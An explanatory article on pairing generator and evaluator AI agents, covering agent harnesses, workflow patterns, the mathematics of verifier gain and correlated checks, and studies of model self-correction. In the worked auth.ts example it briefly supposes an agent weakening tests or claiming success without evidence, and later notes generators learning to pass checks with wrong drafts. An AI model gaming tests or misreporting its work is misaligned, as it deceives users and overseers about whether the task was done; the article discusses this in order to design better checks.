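# Pairing generator and evaluator agents to make language-model output more reliable

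## What agents, tools and generator-evaluator pairs are

In a generator-evaluator pair, one AI agent produces a piece of work and another judges it. The generator might write a program, a report or a mathematical proof. The evaluator checks the work against a set of criteria and either accepts it or sends back criticism, which the generator uses to revise it. Engineers use such pairs because language models, the systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude, often produce work that looks finished but contains mistakes, and a person who checked every draft would lose much of the time the model saves. Papers also call the evaluator a verifier, judge, critic, reviewer or grader, and in some systems an ordinary program, such as a set of software tests, fills the role.

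Whether the evaluator makes the output more reliable depends on what the generator and evaluator can each see and do, and on what ends their exchange. The software around the language model determines all of this, because the model can do very little on its own.

### From a language model to an agent

A language model takes a sequence of tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and computes a probability for every token that could come next. To generate text, a program draws one token from that distribution, adds it to the end of the sequence and runs the model again. Liu (2026), in *Notes on Generative AI for Mathematical Research*, writes the model as a function from finite sequences of tokens to probability distributions over the vocabulary. That function doesn't open files, run commands or store past conversations. The only information available to the model is what it learned in training,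 which is stored in its parameters, and the text it is given, which is called the context. The context window is the maximum amount of text the model can process at once.

Even a chatbot needs a program around the model to store the earlier messages, add the new one and send them all through the model again. Trivedy (2026), in *The Anatomy of an Agent Harness*, calls this program a harness and defines an agent as "Agent = Model + Harness". By this definition, the harness is everything except the model, including the instructions, the tools, the files, the sealed-off computer on which commands run and the rules for when to stop.

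Liu adopts the equation and also defines a harness by its purpose, which is to manage context so that at every step the model gets whatever is useful for the task and nothing irrelevant or misleading. This is the more helpful of the two definitions for generator-evaluator pairs, because the generator and evaluator are often the same model, differing only in what the harness gives each.

An agent's context at the start of a job typically includes the system prompt, which is a set of standing instructions on the agent's role and rules, and descriptions of its tools. *Unrolling the Codex agent loop* (Bolin, 2026) shows that in Codex, OpenAI's coding agent, each description contains the tool's name, a line on what it does and a list of the arguments it takes. For example, the tool for running commands takes a command, a working directory and a time limit. Codex then adds messages about which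 folders the agent may write to and which directory it is working in, followed by the user's request.

A tool call is a piece of structured output that names one of these tools and fills in its arguments. The model only writes the request and never runs anything itself, according to Anthropic's guide *How tool use works*. In Bolin's example, the model outputs a call to the command tool with the command `cat README.md`, which prints a file. The harness runs the command, tags the output with the call's identifier, appends the call and its output to the context, and runs the model again. This repeats until the model produces a message with no tool call.

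### One task traced through the loop

Anthropic's *How the agent loop works*, a manual page for developers, describes step by step how an agent handles the user request "Fix the failing tests in auth.ts". A software test is a short program that runs a piece of code and checks that the result is correct. Here the code is in `auth.ts` and its tests are in `auth.test.ts`.

| Turn | Output of the model | Action of the harness | Added to the context |
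|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | A call to run `npm test`, the command that starts the project's tests | Runs the tests | The call and the test report: three failures |
| 2 | Calls to read `auth.ts` and `auth.test.ts` | Opens both files | The text of both files |
| 3 | A call to edit `auth.ts`, then a call to run the tests again | Changes the file and runs the tests | The result of the edit and a new report: all three tests pass |
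| 4 | A sentence announcing that the bug is gone and the tests pass, with no tool call | Ends the loop and gives the user the sentence and the cost | The sentence |

The model can make the edit in turn 3 because the context by then contains the failure report from turn 1 and the code from turn 2. Each turn adds to the context without removing anything, and one large file can take up thousands of tokens. When the window is nearly full, the harness replaces the older part of the conversation with a summary. Developers call this compaction, and it can lose an instruction from the start of the job. The harness can also hand part of the work to a subagent, which starts with a fresh context that has none of the parent's conversation and returns only its final answer. Many evaluators are subagents.

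A developer can cap the number of turns with tool calls or the money spent, but the harness applies neither cap by default. A cap of two turns would have stopped this agent before it edited anything.

Without a cap, the model's own output ends the loop, because the harness treats any message without a tool call as the end of the job, whether or not the message is true. In this example, the model had evidence for its claim because it ran the tests again after its edit. If it had skipped that run, the loop would have ended the same way and the user might have read the same sentence. Even the test report would have looked the same if the model had weakened the three tests in `auth.test.ts`. An evaluator, which can be a second agent or a test that the generator cannot change, is meant to catch such unsupported claims.

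### Workflows, agents and teams

The model chose every step of that repair; no programmer had written into the harness that it should read the files after running the tests. Anthropic's *Building effective agents*, written by Erik Schluntz and Barry Zhang in December 2024, reserves the word "agent" for systems like this, in which the model directs its own process, and calls a system a workflow if a programmer has set the path in code. People had used "agent" loosely until then. In a post with the same title, the blogger Willison complained that most people who say "agent" assume everyone else shares their definition, and he praised the piece for choosing one definition and keeping to it.

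A workflow is more predictable than an agent, but an agent can handle jobs whose steps can't be listed in advance. Agents also cost more, and an early error can spoil everything that follows. Many systems combine the two. Anthropic's *Common workflow patterns for AI agents* (2026) compares this combination to an assembly line, where the order of the stations is fixed but the worker at each station still makes decisions. Most generator-evaluator pairs work this way, with code that makes the two agents take turns drafting and judging, while each agent may search, read files and run programs in any order during its turn.

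There are several other ways to combine model calls or agents. In a chain, each call works on the output of the one before it. For example, one call writes an outline, a simple program checks it, and another call writes the document. Parallel workers either handle separate parts of a task at the same time or all attempt the same task, in which case a program takes a vote or selects one attempt. (Selecting one of *n* independent attempts is called best-of-*n*.) A coordinator divides up a job as it goes along, hands the parts to workers and assembles their results. Anthropic's *Multi-agent coordination patterns* (2026) gives the example of a code review in which one worker looks for security holes while others look at test coverage and style. In a debate, several instances of a model answer the same question, read one another's answers and argue or revise for a few rounds.

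Unlike a chain, a generator-evaluator loop can send work back to an earlier step. If the evaluator rejects a draft, the same generator revises it with the evaluator's criticism in its context. Anthropic has called this pattern "evaluator-optimizer" and "generator-verifier" at different times, and describes it as the simplest arrangement of several agents and one of the most widely deployed.

### The loop as an algorithm

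Written out in full, the loop has six steps.

1. Criteria. Before the work begins, someone writes down what an acceptable output must satisfy.
2. Draft. The generator receives the task and produces a first version.
3. Judgment. The evaluator receives the task, the criteria and the current draft, and returns a verdict, usually with feedback.
4. Stopping rule. If the verdict is a pass, the harness returns the draft and the loop ends.
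5. Limit on rounds. If the number of judgments has reached a maximum set beforehand, the harness stops anyway and falls back on something else, such as handing the matter to a person or returning the best draft with a warning.
6. Revision. Otherwise the generator receives the feedback along with its earlier work and produces a new draft, which goes to step 3.

With a maximum of *n* judgments, the loop costs at most *n* runs of the generator and *n* of the evaluator.

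Anthropic's *Evaluator optimizer* (2024), sample code released with the December piece, implements most of this with two prompts and a short loop. Its generator and evaluator are single model calls without tools. The evaluator receives the task and the draft, but not the generator's notes on its approach. It returns PASS, NEEDS_IMPROVEMENT or FAIL, along with feedback, and the code treats the last two alike. For each revision, the generator receives all its previous drafts but only the latest feedback, so it writes the third draft without the feedback on the first.

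The sample code leaves out step 5. It runs until the evaluator outputs PASS, and the evaluator's instructions permit PASS only when it has no further suggestions. An evaluator that always had another suggestion would keep the loop running forever. Anthropic's later guides warn of two versions of this problem. In one, the evaluator keeps finding small faults and the generator keeps making small changes long after the work has stopped improving. In the other, the generator cannot do what the feedback asks, and the drafts keep swinging back and forth.

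In the worked example that comes with the code, the task is to program a stack, a list from which a program always removes the item it added last, with an extra function that reports the smallest item. Every operation has to take the same time however long the list is. The first draft did this correctly. The evaluator's feedback confirmed this, but its verdict was still NEEDS_IMPROVEMENT, with requests for error messages when the stack is empty, type labels, documentation and some handling of invalid input. The second draft added all four.

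By 2026 developers no longer had to write the loop themselves. Anthropic's *Define outcomes* describes one that the company runs as a service. The user supplies a description of the deliverable for the generator and a rubric, or list of criteria, for the evaluator (here called the "grader"). The loop allows three rounds by default, and the user can raise the limit to as many as 20. The grader can pass a draft, ask for a revision, or return "failed", which means that the rubric does not apply to the deliverable, for instance because the description and the rubric contradict each other. Without the "failed" verdict, the loop would use its remaining rounds on a problem that revision could not fix.

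In *Outcomes*, Nowicki and Bhat (2026) print a complete run of this service. The generator had to write a one-page brief on the economics of public fast-charging stations for electric cars in the United States, using no more than six sources and quoting each word for word. The task listed seven topics, and the rubric defined what counted as covering each one. The passage on demand charges (the part of an electricity bill that depends on peak power draw) needed a figure, either in dollars per kilowatt or as a share of operating costs. The profit or loss of a named charging company had to be cited directly from that company's most recent annual or quarterly report to the US Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC). The grader also had to open every cited page and search it for the quotation.

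The first draft met five of the seven requirements. It discussed demand charges without giving a figure, and it took the net loss of the charging company EVgo from a news site. In the second draft, the generator added a figure of $20 per kilowatt, which met a sixth requirement, and cited a document from the SEC's website for the net loss. The grader rejected the document because it was an earnings press release that EVgo had filed as an attachment, and the rubric excluded press releases. The third draft cited the financial statements and passed. The run took just under 13 minutes.

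Nowicki and Bhat credit the wording of the rubric for both rejections, and the run supports this, since a news article would have satisfied the bare task's request for "named-operator economics". But the grader also appears to have missed a problem in the same run. The rubric required the company's *most recent* report, and the accepted figure was EVgo's loss for 2024. The log dates the run to May 2026, when a report for 2025 would normally have been public. In its final explanation, the grader confirms that the source is an SEC filing but does not mention its date. A verdict of "satisfied" means that the evaluator found nothing more to object to, but some criteria may still be unmet.

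### How the two roles can differ

The generator and evaluator always have different prompts, since the generator produces work and the evaluator judges it. Designers can also give the two agents different context, tools, models or training.

Generators and evaluators are most often separated by giving them different contexts. In Rethlas, a theorem-proving system that Liu helped to develop, the generator keeps one context through all the rounds, so its partial progress and dead ends stay available. Each submitted proof goes to a verifier with a fresh context, which contains the proof and its references but not the reasoning behind them. Liu argues that models accept their own proofs just as human authors do, and that this is why mathematicians send papers to a referee with no stake in the result. Anthropic's grader works on the same principle. The drawback is that an evaluator that starts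 afresh each round has no record of what it asked for in the last one, and may well ask for something different in the next.

The generator and evaluator can have the same tools. In the charging-station run, the grader had every tool the writer had, including the web access it needed to check the quotations. The tools can also differ, to limit what each role can do. Danus, a larger system that Liu describes, has a coordinator, several workers and a verifier. Workers can submit claims to the shared record of established facts, only the verifier can rule on them, and the coordinator can do neither. The harness enforces these limits by controlling which tools each role receives. This is firmer than an instruction in a prompt, because a model may fail to follow an instruction but cannot call a tool that the harness does not offer.

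The evaluator may also be a different model from the generator, such as a larger one, one from another company, or one trained specifically to judge. Anthropic's grader uses the same model as the writer, with a different prompt and a fresh context. Such a pair is still self-checking in the sense that one model judges its own output, even though the harness runs it as two agents.

The form of the evaluator's output limits how the rest of the system can use it. A pass or fail verdict is enough to end the loop or filter a batch of attempts, but it doesn't show the generator what to change. A score can rank attempts, which best-of-*n* requires, but it can end a loop only once someone has chosen a threshold. Written criticism lets the generator revise an attempt to fix specific faults instead of just trying again. Most evaluators return a combination. The verifier in Rethlas returns a summary,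 a list of critical errors, a list of gaps and some hints for repair, and a proof passes only when both lists are empty. Nowicki and Bhat advise fixing the feedback format in the rubric, because the feedback is the generator's only signal. They recommend a line with the totals, followed by one item for each failure that gives the fault and the remedy. They also recommend telling the grader what to ignore, since otherwise it uses up rounds on minor points of style.

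### When the pattern fits

Self-Refine and Reflexion, both from 2023, are the usual references for having a model criticise and revise its output. Anthropic's *Building effective agents*, from December 2024, made this a standard pattern by naming it and giving a test for when to use it. Anthropic recommends the loop when there are clear criteria and repeated refinement brings a measurable gain. It names two signs of a good fit: the model's output gets demonstrably better when a human puts feedback into words, and the model can provide such feedback itself.

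A developer can test both conditions before building anything. The developer first comments on a few drafts by hand and checks whether the revisions improve, then repeats the test with a model's comments. Anthropic's examples include literary translation, where an evaluator can point out nuances that the translator model may miss at first, and searches that take several rounds, where the evaluator decides whether to keep searching.

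Both conditions are about the evaluator's feedback, not the verdict that ends the loop. An evaluator could make useful comments and still be bad at telling correct drafts from incorrect ones. It would then accept some incorrect drafts and send back some correct ones for changes that may break them. Whether the loop does more good than harm depends on how often each happens.

Anthropic's 2026 guidance partly fills this gap. It notes that the pattern assumes judging and producing are separable skills, and that the evaluator may not catch problems reliably when judging a piece of work is as hard as producing it. An evaluator told only to check whether the output is good will approve whatever it receives. The remedy is to write criteria that leave little room for interpretation. For example, the grading service's documentation recommends "The CSV contains a price column with numeric values" over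 "The data looks good". Anthropic also lists cases where the loop is wasteful: first drafts may already be good enough, the user may need an answer at once, or an ordinary program may be able to do the check, as a linter does for coding style.

### Reliability and quality

Reliability is how often the output is right. If a system answers 100 arithmetic problems and gets 93 correct, its reliability on those problems is 93 per cent. Quality is how good an output is on a scale, such as how clearly a report reads or how well a translation carries the tone of the original. Many tasks involve both. In the charging-station brief, a quotation either appears on the cited page or does not, while the argument can be more or less strong. A threshold can turn a quality score into a pass or a fail, but whoever writes the rubric chooses the threshold.

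Product claims tend not to distinguish between the two. Anthropic's *New in Claude Managed Agents* (2026), the announcement that opened the grading service to developers, recommends it both for work that demands exhaustive coverage and for subjective matters such as whether a text matches a company's voice. In Anthropic's tests, the loop raised task success by up to 10 points over an ordinary prompting loop, with the largest gains on the hardest problems. The announcement also reports better "file generation quality", but the figures it gives are again for task success, which rose 8.4 per cent for Word documents and 10.1 per cent for PowerPoint files. These figures measure how often the output met a set standard, not whether a grader can judge a company's voice. In March 2026, Anthropic had advised against using the loop where criteria are too subjective for a model to apply consistently.

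A loop can also raise quality while lowering reliability. In the stack example of 2024, the feedback led to code with better documentation and clearer error messages. But the first draft was already correct, so revising it could not make it more reliable and could make it less so. In response to the comment about invalid input, the second draft rejects any item that is not a whole number, which the task did not require. A program that stored prices such as 9.99 would run with the first version but stop with an error with the second.

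## When a checking step raises reliability and when it lowers it

An evaluator's false acceptance rate is the share of wrong drafts it passes, and its false rejection rate is the share of correct drafts it rejects. The evaluator in the stack example made a false rejection when it sent back a program that already worked.

How much harm a mistake does depends on how the harness handles a rejected draft. It can filter, which means discarding the draft and asking for a new one, or revise, which means asking the generator to change the draft.

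### Filtering

Let *p* be the share of drafts that the generator gets right, *B* the share of right drafts that the evaluator passes (one minus the false rejection rate) and *A* the false acceptance rate. Suppose *p* = 0.5, *B* = 0.9 and *A* = 0.3. Of 100 drafts, 50 are right, and the evaluator passes 45 of them. It also passes 15 of the 50 wrong ones. Sixty drafts get through and 45 of those are right, so a draft that passes has a 0.75 chance of being right. The general formula for this chance, which statisticians call precision, is

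*pB* / (*pB* + (1 − *p*)*A*)

*When Does Verification Pay Off?* (Lu, Teehan and colleagues, 2025) defines verifier gain as precision minus the generator's accuracy. Here the gain is 0.75 − 0.5 = 0.25.

Before the check, the odds that a draft is right are 1 to 1. Among drafts that pass, they are 45 to 15, or 3 to 1. Passing the check multiplies the odds by *B*/*A*, however good the generator is, so the gain is positive whenever the evaluator passes right drafts more often than wrong ones. An evaluator that passes everything, or decides by coin toss, has a gain of zero. Tripling the odds helps less when the generator is already good. It raises the share of right drafts from 50 per cent to 75, but from 95 per cent only to 98.

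Verifier gain assumes that the generator can keep trying until a draft passes. When attempts are limited, the exact success rate is the precision multiplied by the chance that at least one attempt passes (Iyengar, 2026, *Sample, Mix, or Verify?*). In the example, a draft passes with probability 0.6, so the success rate with one attempt is 0.75 × 0.6 = 0.45, which is worse than having no evaluator. The rate rises to 0.63 with two attempts and 0.74 with five, but it cannot exceed 0.75.

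The loss with a single attempt also occurs in practice. Iyengar analysed an agent that repairs bugs in real software projects and a language model that scored each repair. When the agent had one try per bug and the harness withheld every repair scored below 0.5, the share of bugs fixed fell from 32.5 to 25.1 per cent, because the judge rejected some good repairs and nothing replaced them.

A harness can avoid this loss by returning the last draft when none has passed. Lu and colleagues did this when they tested their measure, verifier gain, on 144 generator-evaluator pairs. It predicted the actual improvement better with ten attempts than with three, as expected if it describes the improvement when attempts are unlimited.

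### Revising

Dastidar (2026), in *Where Does Agent Reliability Come From?*, describes revision with four rates. The catch rate *c* is the share of wrong drafts that the evaluator refuses, or 1 − *A*. The fix rate *r* is the share of those that the generator then repairs. The false rejection rate is *f*, and the breakage rate *b* is the share of wrongly refused drafts that the generator spoils while trying to satisfy the evaluator. After one judgment and one revision, accuracy is

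*p*(1 − *fb*) + (1 − *p*)*cr*

The first term counts correct drafts that survive, and the second counts wrong drafts that the loop repairs. The following example compares two evaluators that differ only in how often they reject correct drafts. Both are paired with a generator that is right 80 per cent of the time, with *c* = 0.7, *r* = 0.6 and *b* = 0.5.

| Out of 1,000 drafts | *f* = 0.1 | *f* = 0.3 |
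|---|---|---|
| Right at the start | 800 | 800 |
| Right drafts refused | 80 | 240 |
| Right drafts spoiled | 40 | 120 |
| Wrong drafts repaired | 84 | 84 |
| Right at the end | 844 | 764 |

The loop raises accuracy only if it repairs more drafts than it spoils, which means (1 − *p*)*cr* must be greater than *pfb*. With these numbers, the two sides are equal at a false rejection rate of 0.21. Under this formula, an evaluator that never rejects a correct draft cannot lower accuracy, however few errors it catches. The evaluator in Dastidar's spreadsheet agent came close to this, with no false rejections in its test.

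These differences compound when each step in a job depends on the one before. If each step succeeds 80 per cent of the time, a ten-step job in which every step must be right succeeds with probability 0.8 to the tenth power, or about 0.11. The more lenient evaluator raises this to 0.18, and the stricter one lowers it to 0.07. Dastidar infers that loops should matter most on long chains of steps, but calls this prediction untested.

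The condition also depends on the generator, because a more accurate one gives the evaluator fewer wrong drafts to catch and more right ones to spoil. The evaluator with *f* = 0.3 lowers the accuracy of a generator that is right 80 per cent of the time, but it would raise a 50 per cent generator to 63.5 per cent. Checking stops helping once the generator's accuracy reaches *cr*/(*cr* + *fb*), which is 0.74 here. *PACE* (Sajjadi Mohammadabadi, 2026) proves the same threshold for groups of agents that revise their answers after reading one another's. A developer who moves to a stronger model and keeps the old evaluator could therefore make a useful checking step harmful.

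If the model revises every answer in every round at constant rates, its accuracy also moves towards the crossover. A generator that starts at 90 per cent falls towards 74, and one that starts at 50 rises towards it. Yang, Zhang and colleagues (2025) derived this limit in *A Probabilistic Inference Scaling Theory for LLM Self-Correction* and tested it by asking eight models the same questions again for five rounds. The accuracy curves they calculated from the first round closely matched the results of later rounds. When they varied the starting accuracy, the models still converged on the same final accuracy.

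A generator-evaluator loop differs from that experiment because a draft that passes leaves the loop, and the evaluator judges each revision before it goes out. Suppose the stricter evaluator judges every revision, with each verdict independent of the last and no limit on rounds. A draft that starts out right then has a 0.92 probability of being right when it leaves the loop, and one that starts out wrong has a 0.54 probability. Overall accuracy is 0.84, whereas a single unchecked revision would have lowered accuracy to 0.76. A cap on rounds reduces this gain because some revisions then go out without passing.

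### Repeated checks

If the checks are independent, their effects multiply. If passing one check triples the odds that a draft is correct, passing two multiplies them by nine and passing five by 243. With a generator that is right half the time, a harness that returned only drafts that passed all five checks would be right more than 99 per cent of the time.

Han (2026), in *Partially Correlated Verifier Cascades in LLM Harnesses*, analyses checks that tend to miss the same errors. In the main example, the generator is right half the time, and each check passes every correct draft and 30 per cent of wrong ones. The correlation between two checks' verdicts on the same wrong draft is 0.3, where 0 means independent and 1 means always identical.

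| Checks passed | Reliability if independent | Reliability at correlation 0.3 |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 76.9% | 76.9% |
| 2 | 91.7% | 86.7% |
| 3 | 97.4% | 91.3% |
| 5 | 99.8% | 95.3% |
| 10 | 99.9994% | 98.2% |

At five checks, the calculation that assumes independence underestimates the failure rate by a factor of 20, because the wrong drafts that pass the first check are disproportionately the convincing ones. The second check passes 0.3 + 0.3 × 0.7 = 51 per cent of the wrong drafts that reach it. In Han's model, the third check passes 62 per cent of those that reach it, and the fifth passes 74 per cent. Each extra check takes as much computation as the first but removes a smaller share of the remaining errors.

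An evaluator may miss some errors no matter how many times it checks. Suppose 500 of 1,000 drafts are right, and the evaluator can never catch 10 per cent of the 500 wrong ones. Unlimited checks would remove the other 450 wrong drafts and leave 500 right and 50 wrong, a reliability of 500/550, or about 91 per cent. In general, if a share *p* of drafts is right and a share *u* of the wrong ones always passes, the maximum reliability is *p*/(*p* + (1 − *p*)*u*).

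Han's numbers come from simulation, but other studies have found strong correlation between real evaluators. Kohli (2026), in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, found that a panel of nine language models gave about as much information as 2.18 independent judges. All nine were wrong on 5.1 per cent of the items. If their errors were independent, this would be expected on fewer than one item in the whole test. *Agreement Overstates Evidence* (2026) estimates that a panel of ten is equivalent to about 3.5 independent judges, and reports that changing the model family, prompt style or training seed did not remove the shared errors.

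Repeated checks can also lower reliability if the evaluator sometimes rejects correct drafts. In the example with 500 correct drafts and 50 undetectable wrong ones, suppose each correct draft has a 90 per cent chance of passing each check. The first few checks still help because they remove the wrong drafts that the evaluator can detect. After that, further checks remove only correct drafts. By the twentieth check, about 61 correct drafts and the same 50 wrong ones remain, so reliability is down to 55 per cent. Han shows the same rise and fall with less extreme assumptions. With checks that on average pass 67 per cent of correct drafts and 30 per cent of wrong ones, reliability rises from 69 per cent after one check to a peak of 78.7 per cent after five, then falls to 62 per cent by the twentieth.

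Letting the harness request new drafts does not seem to solve this problem, although Han suggests it does because a false rejection then leads only to another attempt. New drafts contain the same mix of right and wrong answers and go through the same checks, so right and wrong ones pass in the same proportions as before.

A harness can instead take the majority of several verdicts, which rejects fewer correct drafts. Iyengar compared one verdict with the majority of nine, drawn from a pool of eight language-model judges. On MATH-500, which contains competition mathematics problems, the extra verdicts did not help, because a third of the wrong answers fooled at least six of the eight judges. On GPQA, which contains graduate-level science questions, they improved results by as much as 4.8 percentage points. A majority vote amplifies the verdict most judges already give, so it helps where only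 a minority of them accept wrong answers.

Han proposes addressing shared errors with a different kind of check, such as a tool, an outside source of evidence or another model family, although the panel studies give less reason to expect much from changing model family. Changing the evaluator's task can also help. *One-Sided Verification Under Limited Expert Review* (2026) describes a checker for mathematical proofs that splits a proof into parts, proposes specific errors and tests whether each one is real. With about 128,000 tokens per proof and false rejections held to 5 per cent, it caught 86.2 per cent of wrong proofs on one test set, compared with 41.4 per cent for repeated voting at the same token budget.

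A developer can estimate how correlated the checks are by collecting wrong drafts from the generator and running the evaluator twice on each. The ceiling is much harder to measure. In Han's simulations, five verdicts per draft were not enough to distinguish errors that always pass from errors that pass 97 per cent of the time; it took 50.

### What the formulas assume

All of these formulas treat a draft as either right or wrong, and most of the worked examples use one accuracy for every task. Real tasks vary in difficulty, which makes extra attempts less useful than the average accuracy suggests. Iyengar gives the example of Llama-3-8B, a small model that solves competition problems 27 per cent of the time on average. If all the problems were equally hard, the model would solve 96 per cent of them at least once in ten attempts. The real figure is 61 per cent, because the model almost never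 solves about a third of the problems.

On GPQA, the evaluator's error rates changed with the difficulty of the question, and a forecast based on average rates overstated the benefit of extra verdicts about twofold. Error rates also change with the generator. On a set of programming exercises, the share of wrong programs that passed the standard tests ranged from 1.5 per cent for a weak model to 31 per cent for GPT-4o. A developer who changes the generator therefore has to measure the evaluator's error rates again.

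In a loop, the rates can drift even when neither agent changes. A generator that receives the evaluator's feedback may find drafts that pass the evaluator's check but are wrong, so false acceptances can build up over the rounds. Hegazy, Jordan and Dieuleveut (2026), in *Valid Stopping in Adaptive Generator-Verifier Loops*, therefore make no assumption about how the generator adapts. Their stopping rule keeps the expected share of false acceptances below a level the user chooses, but it needs a log of past runs in which someone has established which drafts were right.

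The ten-step calculation assumes that steps fail independently and that no later step can recover from an early mistake. The revision formula holds the fix and breakage rates constant, although the errors left after several rounds are probably the hardest to fix.

### The comparison at equal cost

Even a loop that passes all these tests may be a poor use of money. Self-Refine, for example, calls the model seven times in three rounds of criticism and revision. A gain over a single call doesn't show that the criticism helped, because seven independent attempts might have done as well or better. For questions with short answers, the usual way to combine such attempts is majority voting, which keeps the most common answer.

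*Sample More, Reflect Less* (Mirzaei, 2026) compared the accuracy of different methods with that of majority voting, matched by the total number of tokens generated. It used two sets of mathematics problems and models of 1.5, 3 and 7 billion parameters. Three methods had the model inspect its own output: Self-Refine, a version of Reflexion that always retried, and best-of-eight with the model choosing the winner. They did worse than voting in all 18 comparisons, although only ten of the differences were statistically significant. For example, the largest model scored 66.7 per cent on MATH-500 with Self-Refine, using 2,627 tokens per question. It scored the same with a single attempt that used 543 tokens, and 73.0 per cent with voting that used as many tokens as Self-Refine.

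The best-of-eight test separates the effect of judging from that of extra computation, since the model's choice and the vote can use the same eight answers. Voting beat the model's choice by 5 to 17 points in the two smaller models, but by only 1 to 2 points in the largest, which is within the margin of error. All three models are very small by 2026 standards, so the result may not carry over to the strongest ones. The smallest model also showed zero verifier gain when Reflexion let it decide whether to retry, because it judged its own answer correct on every question and the retry loop never ran.

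One theoretical reason for such results is that an evaluator with the same information as the generator cannot add any. Sajjadi Mohammadabadi proves this for agents that share a prompt and have no outside tools: their messages can't contain more evidence about the right answer than the prompt did. The messages can still help a model use that evidence, but so can further attempts. A test run or a web search, however, adds new evidence. Tran and Kiela (2026), in *Single-Agent LLMs Outperform Multi-Agent Systems*, add that several agents become competitive when a single agent uses its context poorly, which is an argument for giving an evaluator a fresh context.

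New information helps only if the generator can use it. *Try Again, Don't Look Back* (2026) compares two ways for small coding models to retry a failed program: seeing the program and its error, or starting again. Starting again worked better at 1.5 and 3 billion parameters and tied at 7 billion, and it used less compute at all three sizes. Real error messages did no better than placebo feedback, and seeing the failed program made the two smaller models worse. For these models, the tests were useful for filtering out failed programs but not for prompting revisions.

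Many multi-agent systems have looked better than they should because they were compared with a single attempt. Sajjadi Mohammadabadi reviewed nine published studies and found 123 results in which a multi-agent system beat a single attempt and the study also reported repeated sampling. In 53 of them, the system had no advantage over repeated sampling. The paper proposes that a system shows a gain only if it beats a baseline that used at least as many resources, and that a gain is ruled out if a baseline that used no more did equally well. The measure of resources has to be chosen beforehand, since tokens, money and waiting time can lead to different conclusions.

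*Adaptive Replay Refinement* (Bilal, Mohsin and colleagues, 2026) describes a method that revises a solution until a revision changes nothing, then spends the remaining computation on a new attempt. About half of first revisions changed nothing. With equal computation, the method matched majority voting on three of five mathematics benchmarks and scored up to 7.3 points lower on the other two. But on a sample of MATH-500 problems, it was as accurate as voting and took a median of 78.5 seconds per question, compared with 176.5 for voting.

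Voting can also be a weak baseline. If the model's most common answer is wrong, more votes make that answer more likely to win. In *When Self-Consistency Backfires* (2026), which tests small models on hard science questions, 64 votes did slightly worse than one attempt for one model on part of the data, though they helped another by about five points. When the evaluator is a stronger model than the generator, it can instead do the task itself. *Selecting or Solving?* (2026), a study of questions about videos, recommends this wherever the evaluator does no better by choosing among the weaker model's answers than by answering directly. Answering directly also takes less computation, since the evaluator doesn't have to read the candidates.

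Majority voting can't be used for a report or a large program, because no two drafts are the same. For such work, Sajjadi Mohammadabadi recommends comparing the system with a baseline that uses the same total number of tokens to write several independent drafts and then select from or combine them in a single call. Dastidar, whose company sells the spreadsheet agent, lists a similar test, best-of-*n* at a matched budget, among the experiments still to be done.

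## Can a model check its own work? Experiments on self-checking and checking by other models

In 2023, Self-Refine and Reflexion both reported that a language model could improve its answers by writing feedback on its own output and trying again. But later that year, *Large Language Models Cannot Self-Correct Reasoning Yet* (Huang, Chen et al., 2023) reported that when models relied only on their own judgment, reviewing an answer usually lowered accuracy.

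The experiments differed in the information available to the loop. Huang and colleagues used the same basic procedure as the earlier work, in which the model answers a question, reviews its answer, and answers again with the review in its context. They ran up to two rounds on school mathematics (GSM8K), multiple-choice questions about everyday knowledge (CommonSenseQA) and questions that combine several facts (HotpotQA). In one version, as in Reflexion, the harness compared each answer with the answer key and stopped once the answer was right. In the other, the harness had no key and the model decided whether to keep its answer.

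| Model and test | One attempt | Up to two rounds, with the key | Two rounds, without it |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5, GSM8K | 75.9% | 84.3% | 74.7% |
| GPT-3.5, CommonSenseQA | 75.8% | 89.7% | 41.8% |
| GPT-3.5, HotpotQA | 26.0% | 29.0% | 25.0% |
| GPT-4, GSM8K | 95.5% | 97.5% | 89.0% |
| GPT-4, CommonSenseQA | 82.0% | 85.5% | 80.0% |
| GPT-4, HotpotQA | 49.0% | 59.0% | 43.0% |

In the revision formula, an answer key sets the false rejection rate to zero, so the loop cannot change a right answer to a wrong one. The key also reveals which answers are wrong, which helps a great deal on a multiple-choice test. On CommonSenseQA, which offers five options, a model that got two more tries and picked at random among the options it had not yet chosen would correct half its errors. That alone would raise GPT-3.5's accuracy from 75.8 to about 88 per cent, which is most of the gain in the table. GPT-4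 gained 3.5 points on the same test, less than the 9 points that random picking would have added.

Without the answer key, GPT-3.5 kept its first answer to about three quarters of the mathematics problems. When it did change an answer, it more often replaced a right one with a wrong one than the reverse. It changed many more answers on CommonSenseQA, where the wrong options are often plausible and the request to review the answer seems to have pushed the model towards another option. One round of review lowered Llama-2's accuracy on GSM8K from 62 per cent to between 43.5 and 58 per cent, depending on which of three prompts was used. Every model except GPT-3.5 answered at most 200 questions per test, so half a percentage point can be a single question. GPT-4's fall on GSM8K amounts to 13 questions.

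Self-Refine had a different problem, according to Huang and colleagues. One of its tasks was to write text that includes a given set of concepts, and the second draft improved partly because the feedback prompt explained the requirements better than the first prompt did. When Huang and colleagues reran the original prompts, the score rose from 53.0 to 61.1 over seven model calls. When they put the full requirements into the first prompt, a single call scored 81.8, and refining that draft with the original feedback prompts lowered the score to 75.1.

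"Large Language Models Cannot Self-Correct Reasoning Yet" tested debate between three copies of GPT-3.5 on GSM8K. After two rounds and nine responses in total, the copies scored 83.0 per cent, while a majority vote over nine independent answers scored 88.2 per cent.

These results concern tasks with checkable requirements and models that were current in 2023. They provide little evidence about whether a model can improve the tone of a letter. For reasoning problems, though, Huang and colleagues traced the trouble to the judging step, where the models could not distinguish their right answers from their wrong ones.

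### Errors a model could have caught

A model may miss an error because it lacks the knowledge to spot it or because it fails to use knowledge it has. *Self-Correction Bench* (Tsui, 2025) separates these causes by planting the same error either in the model's own output, as if the model had just written it, or in the user's message. If a model corrects "1 + 1 = 3" in the user's message but not in its own output, it has enough arithmetic knowledge to spot the error.

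Tsui calls the difference the self-correction blind spot and defines it as

1 − (accuracy with the error in the model's own output) / (accuracy with the error in the user's message)

The average blind spot across 14 open models was 64.5 per cent. At that average, a model that recovers from 80 per cent of errors in a user's message recovers from about 28 per cent of the same errors in its own output. None of the 14 was a reasoning model, meaning one trained to write out long working before it answers. Tsui also found blind spots of 52.5 per cent in Claude 3.5 Haiku and 41.4 per cent in Claude Sonnet 4, both commercial models.

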